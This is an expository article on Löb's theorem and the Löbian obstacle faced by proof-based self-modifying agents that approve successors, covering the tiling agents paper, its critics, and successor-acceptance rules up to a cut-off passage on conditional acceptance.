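# The Löbian obstacle and the provable safety of self-referential decision rules

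## Provability, consistency and soundness

The Löbian obstacle is a limit on what a reasoner can prove about the reliability of its own proofs, or of anyone else's proofs from the same axioms. It is named after Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Designers of artificial agents care about it because an agent that acts only on proofs meets the limit when it builds a successor. The theorem concerns formal theories, which are collections of axioms with fixed rules of inference. The usual example is Peano arithmetic.

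### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. "First-order" means that its variables range over numbers, not sets of numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication, and a few axioms fix how these behave. The remaining axioms are instances of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, PA has one such axiom for every formula that expresses a property, so it has infinitely many, but a mechanical check can determine whether a given sentence is one of them.

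A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic. "PA proves φ", written PA ⊢ φ, means that some proof in PA ends in φ. Refuting φ means proving its negation, ¬φ.

The language of PA refers only to numbers, not to formulas or proofs. Kurt Gödel gave every formula and every list of formulas a code number, which a machine can compute and decode. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation. An arithmetical formula, Prf(n, φ), expresses that n is the code of a proof of φ. For each n and φ, PA proves Prf(n, φ) if n codes a proof of φ and proves its negation otherwise.

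□φ abbreviates the sentence "there is a number n such that Prf(n, φ)", that is, "φ is provable". The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that the notation is slightly misleading, since □φ contains only the numeral for φ's code, not φ itself. □φ also differs from PA ⊢ φ, which is a statement about PA made from outside it. □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, which PA may prove, refute or leave undecided.

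In what follows T is PA or any theory that extends it by a mechanically recognisable set of axioms, and the box refers to proofs in T unless a subscript names another theory. The box then obeys three rules, the derivability conditions:

- D1. If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- D2. T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3. T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because an actual proof of φ has a specific code n, so T can prove Prf(n, φ) by calculation and conclude that such a number exists. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line, and T can carry out this reasoning about codes. D3 is the argument for D1 carried out within T. Its proof is the most laborious of the three, at about a dozen pages by the estimate in *The Unprovability of Consistency*.

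The list does not include the converse of D1, "if T ⊢ □φ, then T ⊢ φ". Whether the converse holds depends on which of T's theorems are true.

### "Never" and "sometime"

Suppose a program checks each even number in turn, starting from 4, to see whether it is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that is not, it prints "no" and halts.

"The program never prints 'no'" is a "never" claim, or Π1 sentence. It means that for every step t, the program has not printed "no" by step t. We can check any particular t by running the program for t steps. If the program does print "no", a long enough run will refute the claim, but no finite number of successful checks can establish it.

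"The program eventually halts" is a "sometime" claim, or Σ1 sentence, because it says that there is a step t by which the program has halted. One example is enough to prove such a claim. If the program halts at step 5,000, the record of those steps amounts to a proof, and PA can reproduce it. PA therefore proves every true "sometime" claim. It also refutes every false "never" claim, because the counterexample is a finite computation. But PA may prove a true "never" claim through some general argument, or it may have no proof of it.

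□φ is itself a "sometime" claim, since it means that a search through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of φ. T is consistent if the search never finds a proof of a contradiction, so consistency is a "never" claim.

### Consistent, Σ1-sound, sound

A theory T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. If ⊥ stands for a refutable sentence such as 0 = 1, then T is consistent exactly when it does not prove ⊥. In classical logic, this is equivalent to saying that T does not prove every sentence, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. The arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥ expresses T's consistency.

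A theory is sound if all its theorems are true of the natural numbers, which they are supposed to describe. Soundness is a stronger property than consistency, which concerns only what strings of symbols one can derive from others.

If T is consistent, it proves no false claim that a program never does something. Suppose T proves that a program never prints "no", but the program prints it at step 5,000. T also proves what happens at step 5,000, so T contradicts itself. The same argument does not work for claims that something eventually happens. Suppose T proves that a program halts, but the program runs forever. For each particular t, T also proves that the program has not halted by step t. But a proof can use only finitely many of these facts, and no finite number of them contradicts "it halts at some step".

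A theory that proves no false "sometime" claim is called Σ1-sound, or 1-consistent in older texts. Every sound theory is Σ1-sound, and every Σ1-sound theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including false "sometime" claims. A Σ1-sound theory may still prove a false statement of a more complicated form, such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z ...".

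The converse of D1 requires Σ1-soundness. If T proves □φ and T is Σ1-sound, then □φ is true, which means that T proves φ. If T is only consistent, it might prove that a proof of φ exists when none does.

Can T express its own soundness? Not in one sentence, because Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth rules out any formula of arithmetic that picks out the true sentences of arithmetic. The substitute is an infinite family of sentences, the soundness schema:

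□φ → φ, one for every sentence φ.

The instances of the schema □φ → φ, which says that φ is true if T proves it, are all true exactly when T is sound. The instance for ⊥, □⊥ → ⊥, is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the claim that T is consistent. The instances in which φ is a Σ1 sentence, such as a claim that a program halts at some time, together express Σ1-soundness.

### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

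Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, announced in 1931, settles whether T can prove even the weakest of these properties about itself:

**Gödel's second theorem.** If T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.

The result follows from Löb's theorem, as shown below. If T cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker theory can prove it either, so anyone who wants to prove T's consistency must assume something that T does not prove. This does not make PA's consistency doubtful or unknowable. Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 with a form of induction that goes beyond PA. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory also has one.

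The theorem also yields the standard example of a consistent theory that proves a false sentence. The theory is PA with one added axiom, "PA is inconsistent", in symbols □ᴾᴬ⊥. Solovay (2004) gives this example in *PA is consistent*, a posting to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics.

The theory PA + □ᴾᴬ⊥ is consistent if PA is. If it were inconsistent, PA would prove □ᴾᴬ⊥ → ⊥, which is ¬□ᴾᴬ⊥, the consistency of PA. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this if it is consistent. The added axiom is false if PA is consistent. For readers who would rather not assume that PA is consistent, Solovay notes that Q, a much weaker system without induction, can replace PA in the example, and that primitive recursive arithmetic, a very modest theory, then suffices for the whole argument.

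Suppose a program searches through all proofs in PA and halts when it finds a contradiction. The program never halts, but the theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves that it does. For each particular number n, this theory proves that n is not the code of a contradiction in PA, yet it also proves that some number is. The mathematics blogger Yan Sheng describes this as proving an existence claim without being able to exhibit an example. Gödel called a theory without this defect ω-consistent, and *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (2022) notes that every sound theory is ω-consistent.

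Such axioms can be consistent because first-order axioms do not uniquely determine the natural numbers. Non-standard models satisfy every axiom of PA but contain extra elements greater than every natural number. In some of these models, an extra element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of ⊥", although it corresponds to no list of formulas that anyone could write down.

Every proof in PA is also a proof in the larger theory, so the larger theory derives its own inconsistency from "PA is inconsistent", even though it is consistent. It therefore refutes the instance of its own soundness schema for ⊥, although that instance is true. The converse of D1 also fails for this theory, because it proves that it has a proof of ⊥ but has no such proof.

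The second theorem shows only that a consistent theory does not prove its own consistency. Writers sometimes report that such a theory cannot refute its consistency either, an error Koskensilta (2006) corrects in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*. PA does not refute its own consistency because it is Σ1-sound, but a consistent theory without that property may prove, wrongly, that it is inconsistent.

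The distinction goes back to the first incompleteness theorem. Gödel built a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "G is not provable". If T is consistent, T does not prove G. To show that T does not refute G either, he needed more than consistency, and Σ1-soundness is enough. Van Oosten (2013), in *Is PA + ~Con(PA) a complete theory?*, observes that PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is not Σ1-sound. This theory refutes its own G. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that T neither proves nor refutes as long as T is consistent.

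### Löb's theorem

Gödel's theorem rules out one instance of the soundness schema, the one for ⊥, but leaves open how many others T can prove. The answer grew out of a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952. He considered a sentence H that is provably equivalent to □H, so that H expresses its own provability where Gödel's G expresses its own unprovability, and asked whether H is provable. This is not obvious, because H might be true and provable or false and unprovable, and neither supposition leads directly to a contradiction.

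*Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) showed that H is provable. A referee, who was Henkin according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggested the more general statement now called Löb's theorem.

**Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The argument adapts a paradox that Löb includes in the same paper. Let A be any sentence, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is ..." Suppose B is true. Then what it states holds, and its condition is met, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, A is true. But that is what B states, so B is true, and hence so is A. Since A could be any sentence, every sentence is true. The paradox can't be stated in the language of arithmetic, because that language has no formula for "true". It does have a formula for "provable", which the proof uses instead.

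The replacement requires a sentence that refers to itself, and Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies one. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, one can mechanically construct a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ A(code of D). Applying the lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then φ" gives a sentence L that expresses "if L is provable, then φ".

Now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. T proves each of the following lines.

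1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → φ), one half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 4 by D2 again.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by assumption.
9. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □L, from line 10 by D1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ. They show that anyone with a proof of L could extend it to a proof of φ, because the proof of L gives □L → φ, the existence of that proof gives □L, and φ follows. Only line 8 uses the assumption, to infer φ from "φ is provable". Line 9 is exactly the right-hand side of line 1, so L is a theorem. L is therefore provable, and φ follows from line 9.

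Nothing in the twelve lines requires T to be sound, or even consistent. They use the diagonal lemma, D1 to D3 and ordinary logic.

The converse of the theorem is trivial, since a theory T that proves φ also proves every conditional with φ as its conclusion, including "if T proves φ, then φ". So T proves an instance of the soundness schema exactly when it proves the φ in that instance. An instance can be unprovable even when its φ is true. Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed in 1977 that PA does not prove a certain finite version of Ramsey's theorem, which is a true statement about colourings. It follows that PA does not prove "if PA proves this statement, then the statement holds" either.

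T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Call this sentence ψ. Reasoning in T, suppose □ψ and □(□φ → φ). By D3, □□(□φ → φ); from this and □ψ, D2 gives □□φ. D2 applied to □(□φ → φ) gives □□φ → □φ, and □φ follows. So T proves □ψ → ψ, and by Löb's theorem it proves ψ. Adding this principle to the basic rules for the box gives the modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures everything PA can prove about its own provability using only the box and the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* adds that a mechanical procedure can decide which formulas are theorems of GL, although no such procedure exists for the theorems of PA.

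Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem by taking φ to be ⊥. If T proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥, then it proves the equivalent statement □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem, T then proves ⊥, so T is inconsistent.

Both results depend on the box obeying D1 to D3. Rosser's provability formula counts a proof of a sentence only if no proof of the sentence's negation has a smaller code. In a consistent theory, this formula is true of exactly the same sentences as the usual one. Yet T proves its own consistency if "consistent" means "⊥ is not provable in Rosser's sense". Neither result requires an assumption about truth. *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant* (Popescu and Traytel, 2021) gives a computer-checked proof of the second theorem that does not assume the theory is sound.

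### A reasoner inside the theory

Suppose a reasoner believes exactly what PA proves. Given a PA proof of any sentence φ, it will check the lines and believe φ. It needs no opinion about whether PA is reliable, because it reaches φ by following the proof's axioms and inferences one at a time.

Suppose a theory is given the assumption □φ, which states that it can prove φ, but not the proof itself. To derive φ from this assumption, the theory must prove □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this implication only if it can prove φ without the assumption.

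Anyone reasoning from outside PA who takes its axioms to be true can see that every instance of the soundness schema is correct. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* remarks that these sentences would greatly increase our confidence in PA, and that PA fails to prove them. We can add them to PA as new axioms, but the resulting theory has its own soundness schema, to which Löb's theorem applies again.

Provability differs from knowledge. Most logics of knowledge take "if one knows φ, then φ" as an axiom. The reasoner accepts each proof it sees but cannot assert in general that whatever it can prove is true. Because of this difference, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against comparing the two notions or combining them in one system.

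## An agent that must prove its successor safe

Unlike a reasoner that only checks proofs one at a time, an agent that builds another agent must assess its own reliability, because it has to judge proofs that nobody has written yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalised this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published in October 2013. They say a design "tiles" if an agent with that design approves successors of the same design, which approve further successors of that design, and so on.

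The demand for proof arises because small risks accumulate over many rewrites. If a program rewrites itself a million times, and each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the program has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced an early draft of the paper, Yudkowsky (2013) therefore argued that statistical tests are unsuitable for changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents the goals. A proof adds no new chance of failure at each step, provided that its axioms are sound (true), which is a stronger condition than consistency.

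### The model

The first agent, A1, works in a deterministic world that it can describe in a formal theory T1, which contains PA. A1 has a goal, and it counts an outcome as acceptable if the goal comes about or if nothing of importance changes. Let OK be the sentence that the outcome is acceptable, and do(a) the sentence that an agent performs action a. Safe(a) abbreviates do(a) → OK. A1 has this action criterion:

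A1 performs a only if T1 ⊢ Safe(a).

A1 can build a successor, A0, which reasons in a theory T0 and performs an action only if T0 proves that action safe. Before building A0, A1 needs a proof in T1 that doing so leads to an acceptable outcome. A1 does not have to prove that A0 will reach the goal. If A0 searches for a long time and finds no action it can prove safe, it does nothing, and nothing important changes.

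A1 has to find this proof by reasoning from A0's design about all of A0's possible actions at once. It can't expect to work out in advance what A0 will do, because the point of building a better reasoner is that it will find actions its builder has not thought of. The natural argument has five lines, each of which T1 must prove.

1. If A1 builds A0, then A0 performs an action a only if □₀Safe(a).
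2. If A1 builds A0 and A0 performs no action, then OK.
3. For every action a, □₀Safe(a) → Safe(a).
4. If A1 builds A0 and A0 performs some action, then OK.
5. If A1 builds A0, then OK.

The box with the subscript 0 denotes provability in T0. A1 can verify line 1 by reading A0's program, which sends no command to the motors until a proof checker has accepted a proof. Line 2 holds because an idle A0 disturbs nothing. For line 4, suppose A0 performs a. By line 1, T0 proves Safe(a). By line 3, Safe(a) is true, which means that if A0 performs a, the outcome is acceptable. A0 does perform a, so OK holds. Line 5 follows from lines 2 and 4, since A0 either acts or does not.

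Line 3 is the only inference that neither the code nor ordinary logic justifies. In it, A1 concludes that a statement is true because A0 proved it. The instances of this inference belong to the soundness schema for T0, and T1 has to prove them.

Suppose both agents use the same theory, T. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for a particular action only if T proves Safe(a). A1 could therefore complete the argument only if T could prove that every action open to A0 is safe, in which case A1 would not need to rely on A0's criterion.

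The result is odd because A1 acts on proofs in T, yet it can't approve a machine designed to do the same.

How much soundness line 3 requires depends on the goal. If the goal is that something eventually happens, T0 could be consistent and still prove Safe(a) when it is false, just as PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves that an endless search halts. For such goals, A1 has to establish that A0's theorems are true, not only that they never contradict each other.

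### Each successor weaker than the last

A1 can complete the argument if its theory, T1, is stronger than A0's theory, T0. T1 needs the full soundness schema for T0 to cover whatever A0 might prove. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T0 does not prove that schema, so T1 must prove something that T0 does not.

Starting from a sound theory T, such as PA, we can build theories that stand in this relation. T+1 is T together with the soundness schema for T. Since line 3 concerns every action, the schema has to cover formulas with a variable as well as single sentences. For each formula φ(x), it includes the axiom that for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n). T+2 adds the same schema for T+1, and so on. All of these theories are sound because T is.

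An agent that uses T+3 can approve a successor that uses T+2. That successor can approve one that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. The chain stops there, unless the last agent accepts a successor that uses a theory weaker than T. Starting with T+1000 makes the chain longer, but it still ends.

An agent that starts with a theory stronger than every T+n still gets only a finite chain of successors. T+ω contains the axioms of every T+n, where ω is the first ordinal after all the counting numbers. An agent that uses T+ω can approve a successor that uses T+n for any n, but not one that uses T+ω, because Löb's theorem applies to that theory too. It has to choose some n, such as a million, and the chain then has at most a million steps left. An agent that uses T+ω+1 could approve a successor that uses T+ω, but that successor would face the same choice.

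Ordinals continue the counting numbers into the infinite, and larger ones give still stronger theories. But by definition, no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. Since each successor's theory must have a smaller ordinal than its builder's, every chain of successors that starts in this hierarchy is finite, however large its first ordinal.

Each step down also loses theorems, including some with no obvious connection to proofs. One is about Goodstein sequences. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. Writing that term in powers of 3 in the same way, replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and takes more than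 10 to the power of 121 million steps to reach 0.

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. The proof replaces the base in each term with ω. So 4, written as 2², becomes ω^ω, and 26, which is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2. The next term becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it. The sequence must end because ordinals cannot decrease forever, which is the same fact that limits the chain of successors.

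For each particular starting number n, the claim that the sequence reaches 0 is a true "sometime" claim, so PA proves it. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove the general statement, "for every n, the sequence from n reaches 0". PA does prove that, for every n, it has a proof of the claim about n, because a single recipe produces all these proofs. PA+1 has an axiom that lets it derive the general statement from this fact.

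One example is a machine that computes the Goodstein sequence from any number a customer types and rings a bell when the sequence reaches 0. The goal is for the bell to ring whatever the customer types. An agent that uses PA+1 can prove that it may safely deliver this machine, but its successor, which uses PA, cannot. A model meant to describe a self-improving agent therefore ends up with agents that can justify less and less. The agents lose ability along the chain, but an outside observer who takes the strongest theory in the chain to be sound can still be confident that every agent in it acts safely.

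### What the authors wanted from a solution

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out four desiderata for an agent that escapes this situation:

- Indefinite tiling: the agent can approve a successor that is as strong as itself, which can do the same in turn, with no last member of the chain.
- Coherent quantified belief: if the agent's theory proves "for every n, I can prove φ(n)", it also proves "for every n, φ(n)".
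- Reflective trust: the agent can rely on conclusions that it knows it could reach, or will reach, by its own methods.
- Naturalistic trust: the agent can rely on the proofs of other reasoners that it comes across or builds in its environment.

The mathematician Nik Weaver took part in a MIRI workshop in December 2013 and wrote up versions of these problems the same month. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates naturalistic trust with a machine, M, that may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence, A. To save effort, M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in M's own theory and signals when it finds one. The assistant later signals that it has proved A.

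M still can't act. It knows that the assistant reasons correctly in M's own theory, so it knows that A is provable there. But M may act only if it proves A, and to get from the provability of A to A it would need an instance of the soundness schema. The assistant can help only by supplying the full proof, which M must then check line by line, although it knows in advance that the check will succeed.

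Weaver's example of reflective trust leaves out the assistant. M finds a short proof that A is provable, and even a procedure for writing out the proof of A, but the proof of A is astronomically long. M cannot carry out the procedure, so it can't act on A even though it knows that its own rules can prove it. A designer could deal with both cases by letting M act on a proof that A is provable, though Weaver describes further cases that this change does not cover.

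PA lacks coherent quantified belief, as the Goodstein example shows, and Weaver proves that no better theory has it. Let S be any theory that contains PA and has a mechanically recognisable set of axioms, and let φ(g) say that g is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S. Take any number g. If g is not the code of such a proof, a finite calculation confirms it, so S proves φ(g). If g is the code of such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(g). Either way, S proves φ(g). This argument can be carried out in S, so S proves "for every g, S proves φ(g)".

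If S had coherent quantified belief, it would prove "for every g, φ(g)", which is a statement of its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. So no consistent theory of this kind can satisfy the desideratum as stated. Weaver still thinks it reasonable to want M to act when it has proved that every instance is provable. He proposes a logic with a predicate for what one may rightly assert, so that such a proof can license M to act.

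### Is the obstacle real?

People rely on their own reasoning without having proved it sound, and many delegate work to assistants. This may suggest that the model is at fault. In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, Morgan Rogers argues that it is, because it treats reasoning as nothing but the manipulation of symbols.

Symbols have no inherent meaning, so an agent that applies a logic L to the world needs a map from the formulas of L to things in its environment. Whether L is sound depends on that map. Rogers gives the example of a chess program that lacks the rule for castling. It can apply its rules of inference correctly and still reach false conclusions about the game. No proof inside L can guarantee that the map is right. Rogers considers this a condensed form of Hume's problem of induction, which is that we have no purely logical ground for expecting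 our inferences to hold in the world.

Yet an agent that acts on its conclusions must already take them to be true of its environment. Rogers calls this a metalogical belief, a belief about L that is not itself a formula of L. It covers any valid proof in L, whoever finds it. A1 can therefore rely on A0's proofs for the same reason it relies on its own, and can delegate proofs to subordinates with more computing power. On this view, the obstacle disappears once we admit such beliefs. Rogers accepts Löb's theorem and the 2013 paper's mathematics, and disputes only their relevance.

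Rogers also warns against adding the belief to the agent's axioms, arguing that Löb's theorem would make the enlarged logic, L′, inconsistent. The essay's main critic in the comments replied that this confuses two beliefs. "L is sound" is a harmless axiom, because L′ is sound if L is. The inconsistency comes only from adding "L together with this very belief is sound". An agent with the harmless belief can trust agents that use L, but not agents that hold the same extra belief. In the notation used above, Rogers's agent uses T+1 and can vouch for T, which is the first step of the hierarchy again. Rogers accepted the distinction, but noted that an agent that tried to justify each added belief would need one stronger logic after another, and saw this as a reason to keep such beliefs out of the reasoning system.

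The critic also asked what the agent would do differently. Rogers answered that its reasoning does not change. If so, A1 is still the agent from the 2013 paper, with the same action criterion, and it still fails to find a proof that building A0 is safe. The critic objected that a belief is useless to the agent if it plays no part in how the agent reasons or decides.

When pressed for a design, Rogers proposed that both agents hold the larger logic L′ but accept only proofs in L. A0 needs no beliefs about soundness, since A1 requires only valid proofs in L from it. A1 can then approve A0 if A1 may use L′ when it decides to build. But A0, which may act only on proofs in L, cannot approve a successor like itself. The critic compared this arrangement to a lobotomy for the successor. If A1 accepts the same restriction as A0, it can't approve A0 either.

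Part of the dispute was over the word "trust". Rogers held that a definition on which an agent fails to trust itself must be a bad one. The critic took trusting an agent to mean being willing to leave critical tasks to it, and the agents in the 2013 paper are unwilling to do this. In a much later comment, the critic called it "wrong and silly" to have insisted on a definition that forces the obstacle, and noted that the paper claims only that Löb's theorem *naively* seems to present one.

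That concession doesn't change the derivation. Line 3 does not contain the word "trust", so defining the word won't help prove the line. Rogers is right about people outside the system. A designer who believes that T is sound can build A1, let A1 build A0, and have good reason to be content with both. But A1 can't use that reason as long as it may build only what it can prove safe. We could change its criterion to let it rely partly on a belief about soundness, but that would be a new design, and we would have to show that it is safe.

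The critic also noted that the obstacle concerns only chains of reasoning that the agent has not foreseen. It does not stop an agent from accepting a proof it already has, or from relying on a future self whose behaviour it can simulate.

### Believing that one's beliefs are consistent

Rogers assumes that an agent can believe its logic is consistent as long as it holds this belief outside the logic. Wolfgang Schwarz (2025), in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, gives an argument that casts doubt even on this. He is writing about J. R. Lucas's 1961 claim that Gödel's theorem shows that the human mind exceeds any machine, rather than about artificial agents. Schwarz suspects that Lucas's claim relies on a coherent account of our own mathematical beliefs, which we may not have.

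Suppose a machine could list all the mathematical sentences that I believe, and suppose they are consistent with PA. Let Der(φ) mean that φ follows in PA from sentences I believe. Der obeys the derivability conditions D1 to D3. D3, the hard one, holds because a finite search will find any belief that a machine can list, which makes Der(φ) a "sometime" claim. Löb's theorem therefore applies to everything that follows from my beliefs. As a result, ¬Der(0 = 1), which means that my beliefs lead to no contradiction, doesn't follow from my beliefs, so it can't be one of them. It seems that I can't consistently believe that my mathematical beliefs are consistent.

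The assumption about a machine may not be essential. Schwarz sketches a proof that replaces it with the assumption that whenever I believe something, I also believe that I believe it. Under that assumption, even a mind that no program could imitate would face the same limit. He concludes that our ordinary concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, much as the liar paradox suggests our concept of truth is, and that we can still use them because the inconsistency does not show up in most contexts.

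In April 2026 a reader found a gap in the argument. "My mathematical beliefs are consistent" is a statement about a person, and is not obviously a mathematical belief. Someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 could believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent without believing the intricate arithmetical sentence ¬Der(0 = 1). Schwarz accepted the point but still suspects that there is a real paradox. He already finds it strange that ¬Der(0 = 1) cannot follow from what one believes.

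The gap allows for the kind of belief that Rogers describes, which its holder keeps separate from premises. A person may well have such beliefs, but one would not help A1. A1's confidence in T0 has to appear as line 3 of a formal proof, and any sentence there is either already a theorem or a new premise to which Löb's theorem applies in turn.

### What the authors claimed for the problem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect the difficulty to stop anyone from building AI. The announcement calls the paper's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" and first-order logic a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip. A defender of the paper wrote in the comments that Löb's theorem would not, by default, have troubled anyone able to build a safe AI.

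Yudkowsky justified the work by analogy with chess. He argued that someone who could not describe a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power would be confused about what playing chess involves, and would have no hope of building a machine that plays with limited computing power. The description alone would not be nearly enough to build Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997. He allowed that the analogy might not hold for self-modifying AI.

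One commenter objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any single one would almost certainly prove irrelevant. The reply was that a precise model is useful even if it is wrong, because it lets people state exactly which properties it lacks. The paper's abstract does some of this, reporting that its technical ways round the obstacle only partly resolve the underlying puzzles, and that a fundamental criterion for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities remains an open problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies tiling for agents that maximise expected utility, and cites the "serious obstacles" that Löb's theorem raised for agents that act on proofs.

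## Rules for accepting a successor

A1, the agent in the 2013 paper, applies the same criterion to building a successor as to any other action. A smaller model separates the decision to accept a successor from everything else the agent does, which makes it easier to try different criteria and prove which successors each one accepts.

### The chocolate problem

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts under the name cousin_it, described the model in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017). A computer program X receives one of two questions:

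- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program, Y. Do you accept it as your successor?

Saying yes to chocolate stands for behaving well. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. Let Win(X) be the arithmetical sentence that X is a winner. If X is a winner and accepts Y, then Y is also a winner, because Y and every program reachable from Y through a chain of acceptances are also reachable from X.

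X can consult an oracle that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence, so X doesn't need to account for how long a proof search would take.

Slepnev's problem, which has no scores, simplifies a game from Benya Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012). In Fallenstein's game, the player starts with a score of one, and an opponent shows a program in each round. The player can take the winnings, self-destruct and lose everything, or double down. Doubling down doubles the score, but the program just shown then makes the next move for the player. The opponent wants the game to end in self-destruction, so the player should double down only on programs that never self-destruct and are equally careful about the programs they double down on.

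### Rules that accept too little

All the programs below say yes to chocolate, and they differ only in which successors they accept.

The simplest rule is to accept nobody. A program with this rule is a winner, but it can never improve.

A program can also accept exact copies of itself. To do this, it needs its own source code, which it can get through a standard programming technique called quining. Every chain of successors then consists of identical programs that answer yes to chocolate, so the program is a winner. But it rejects a copy with one variable renamed, or a faster version that does the same thing.

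The proof rule looks at what Y does instead of how someone wrote it:

Accept Y if and only if PA ⊢ Win(Y).

If PA is sound, every program that X accepts under this rule really is a winner, so X is one as well. X accepts both of the programs just described. It does not accept itself, and the reason is Gödel's second theorem. Let N be a program that says no to chocolate and accepts nobody. PA proves each of these lines:

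1. Win(X) → X does not accept N, because N says no to chocolate.
2. X does not accept N → ¬□Win(N), by the proof rule.
3. ¬□Win(N) → ¬□⊥, because if PA proved a contradiction it would prove everything, including Win(N).
4. Win(X) → ¬□⊥, from lines 1 to 3.

If PA proved Win(X), it would therefore prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. So X finds no proof that X is a winner and rejects itself. This rules out every argument in PA for accepting X, whereas for A1 we saw only that the natural argument for building A0 fails at one line.

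Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from outside this literature, runs into the same trouble. It rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. When readers of Patrick LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015) asked whether the obstacle applies to this machine, a reply quoted a MIRI paper in which the answer is yes. To switch to a version with a slightly different proof searcher, the machine has to show that the new version's rewrites will be useful, and the obvious way is to show that whatever the new version proves is true.

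### Assuming one's own reliability

Slepnev looked for a better rule in game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In one variant, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Suppose each program cooperates if and only if PA proves that the other cooperates, and let B be the sentence "both cooperate". If PA proves B, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself. PA can prove this implication, so PA ⊢ □B → B, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ B. Both programs therefore cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different styles. Researchers call this Löbian cooperation.

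Slepnev argues in a companion post, *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017), that accepting a successor is the same kind of problem, since in both cases the result depends on another agent that is too complex to fully understand. A commenter pointed out that a stranger can show you fake source code, whereas an agent that builds its own successor knows what it has built. This makes the successor problem easier in one respect, but it doesn't remove the obstacle, which arises in the chocolate problem even though X has Y's true source code.

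Carried over to successors, the idea suggests a conditional rule:

Accept Y if and only if PA ⊢ Win(X) → Win(Y).

X accepts itself under this rule, because Win(X) → Win(X) is a tautology. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. Unfortunately, as Slepnev notes, it accepts all the losers too. To see why, take any program Y and let C be the sentence Win(X) → Win(Y). PA proves:

1. □C → X accepts Y, by the conditional rule.
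2. X accepts Y → (Win(X) → Win(Y)), because a winner accepts only winners.
3. □C → C, from lines 1 and 2.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves C, so X accepts Y. The argument uses no information about Y, so it also shows that X accepts N, which refuses chocolate, and X is therefore a loser.

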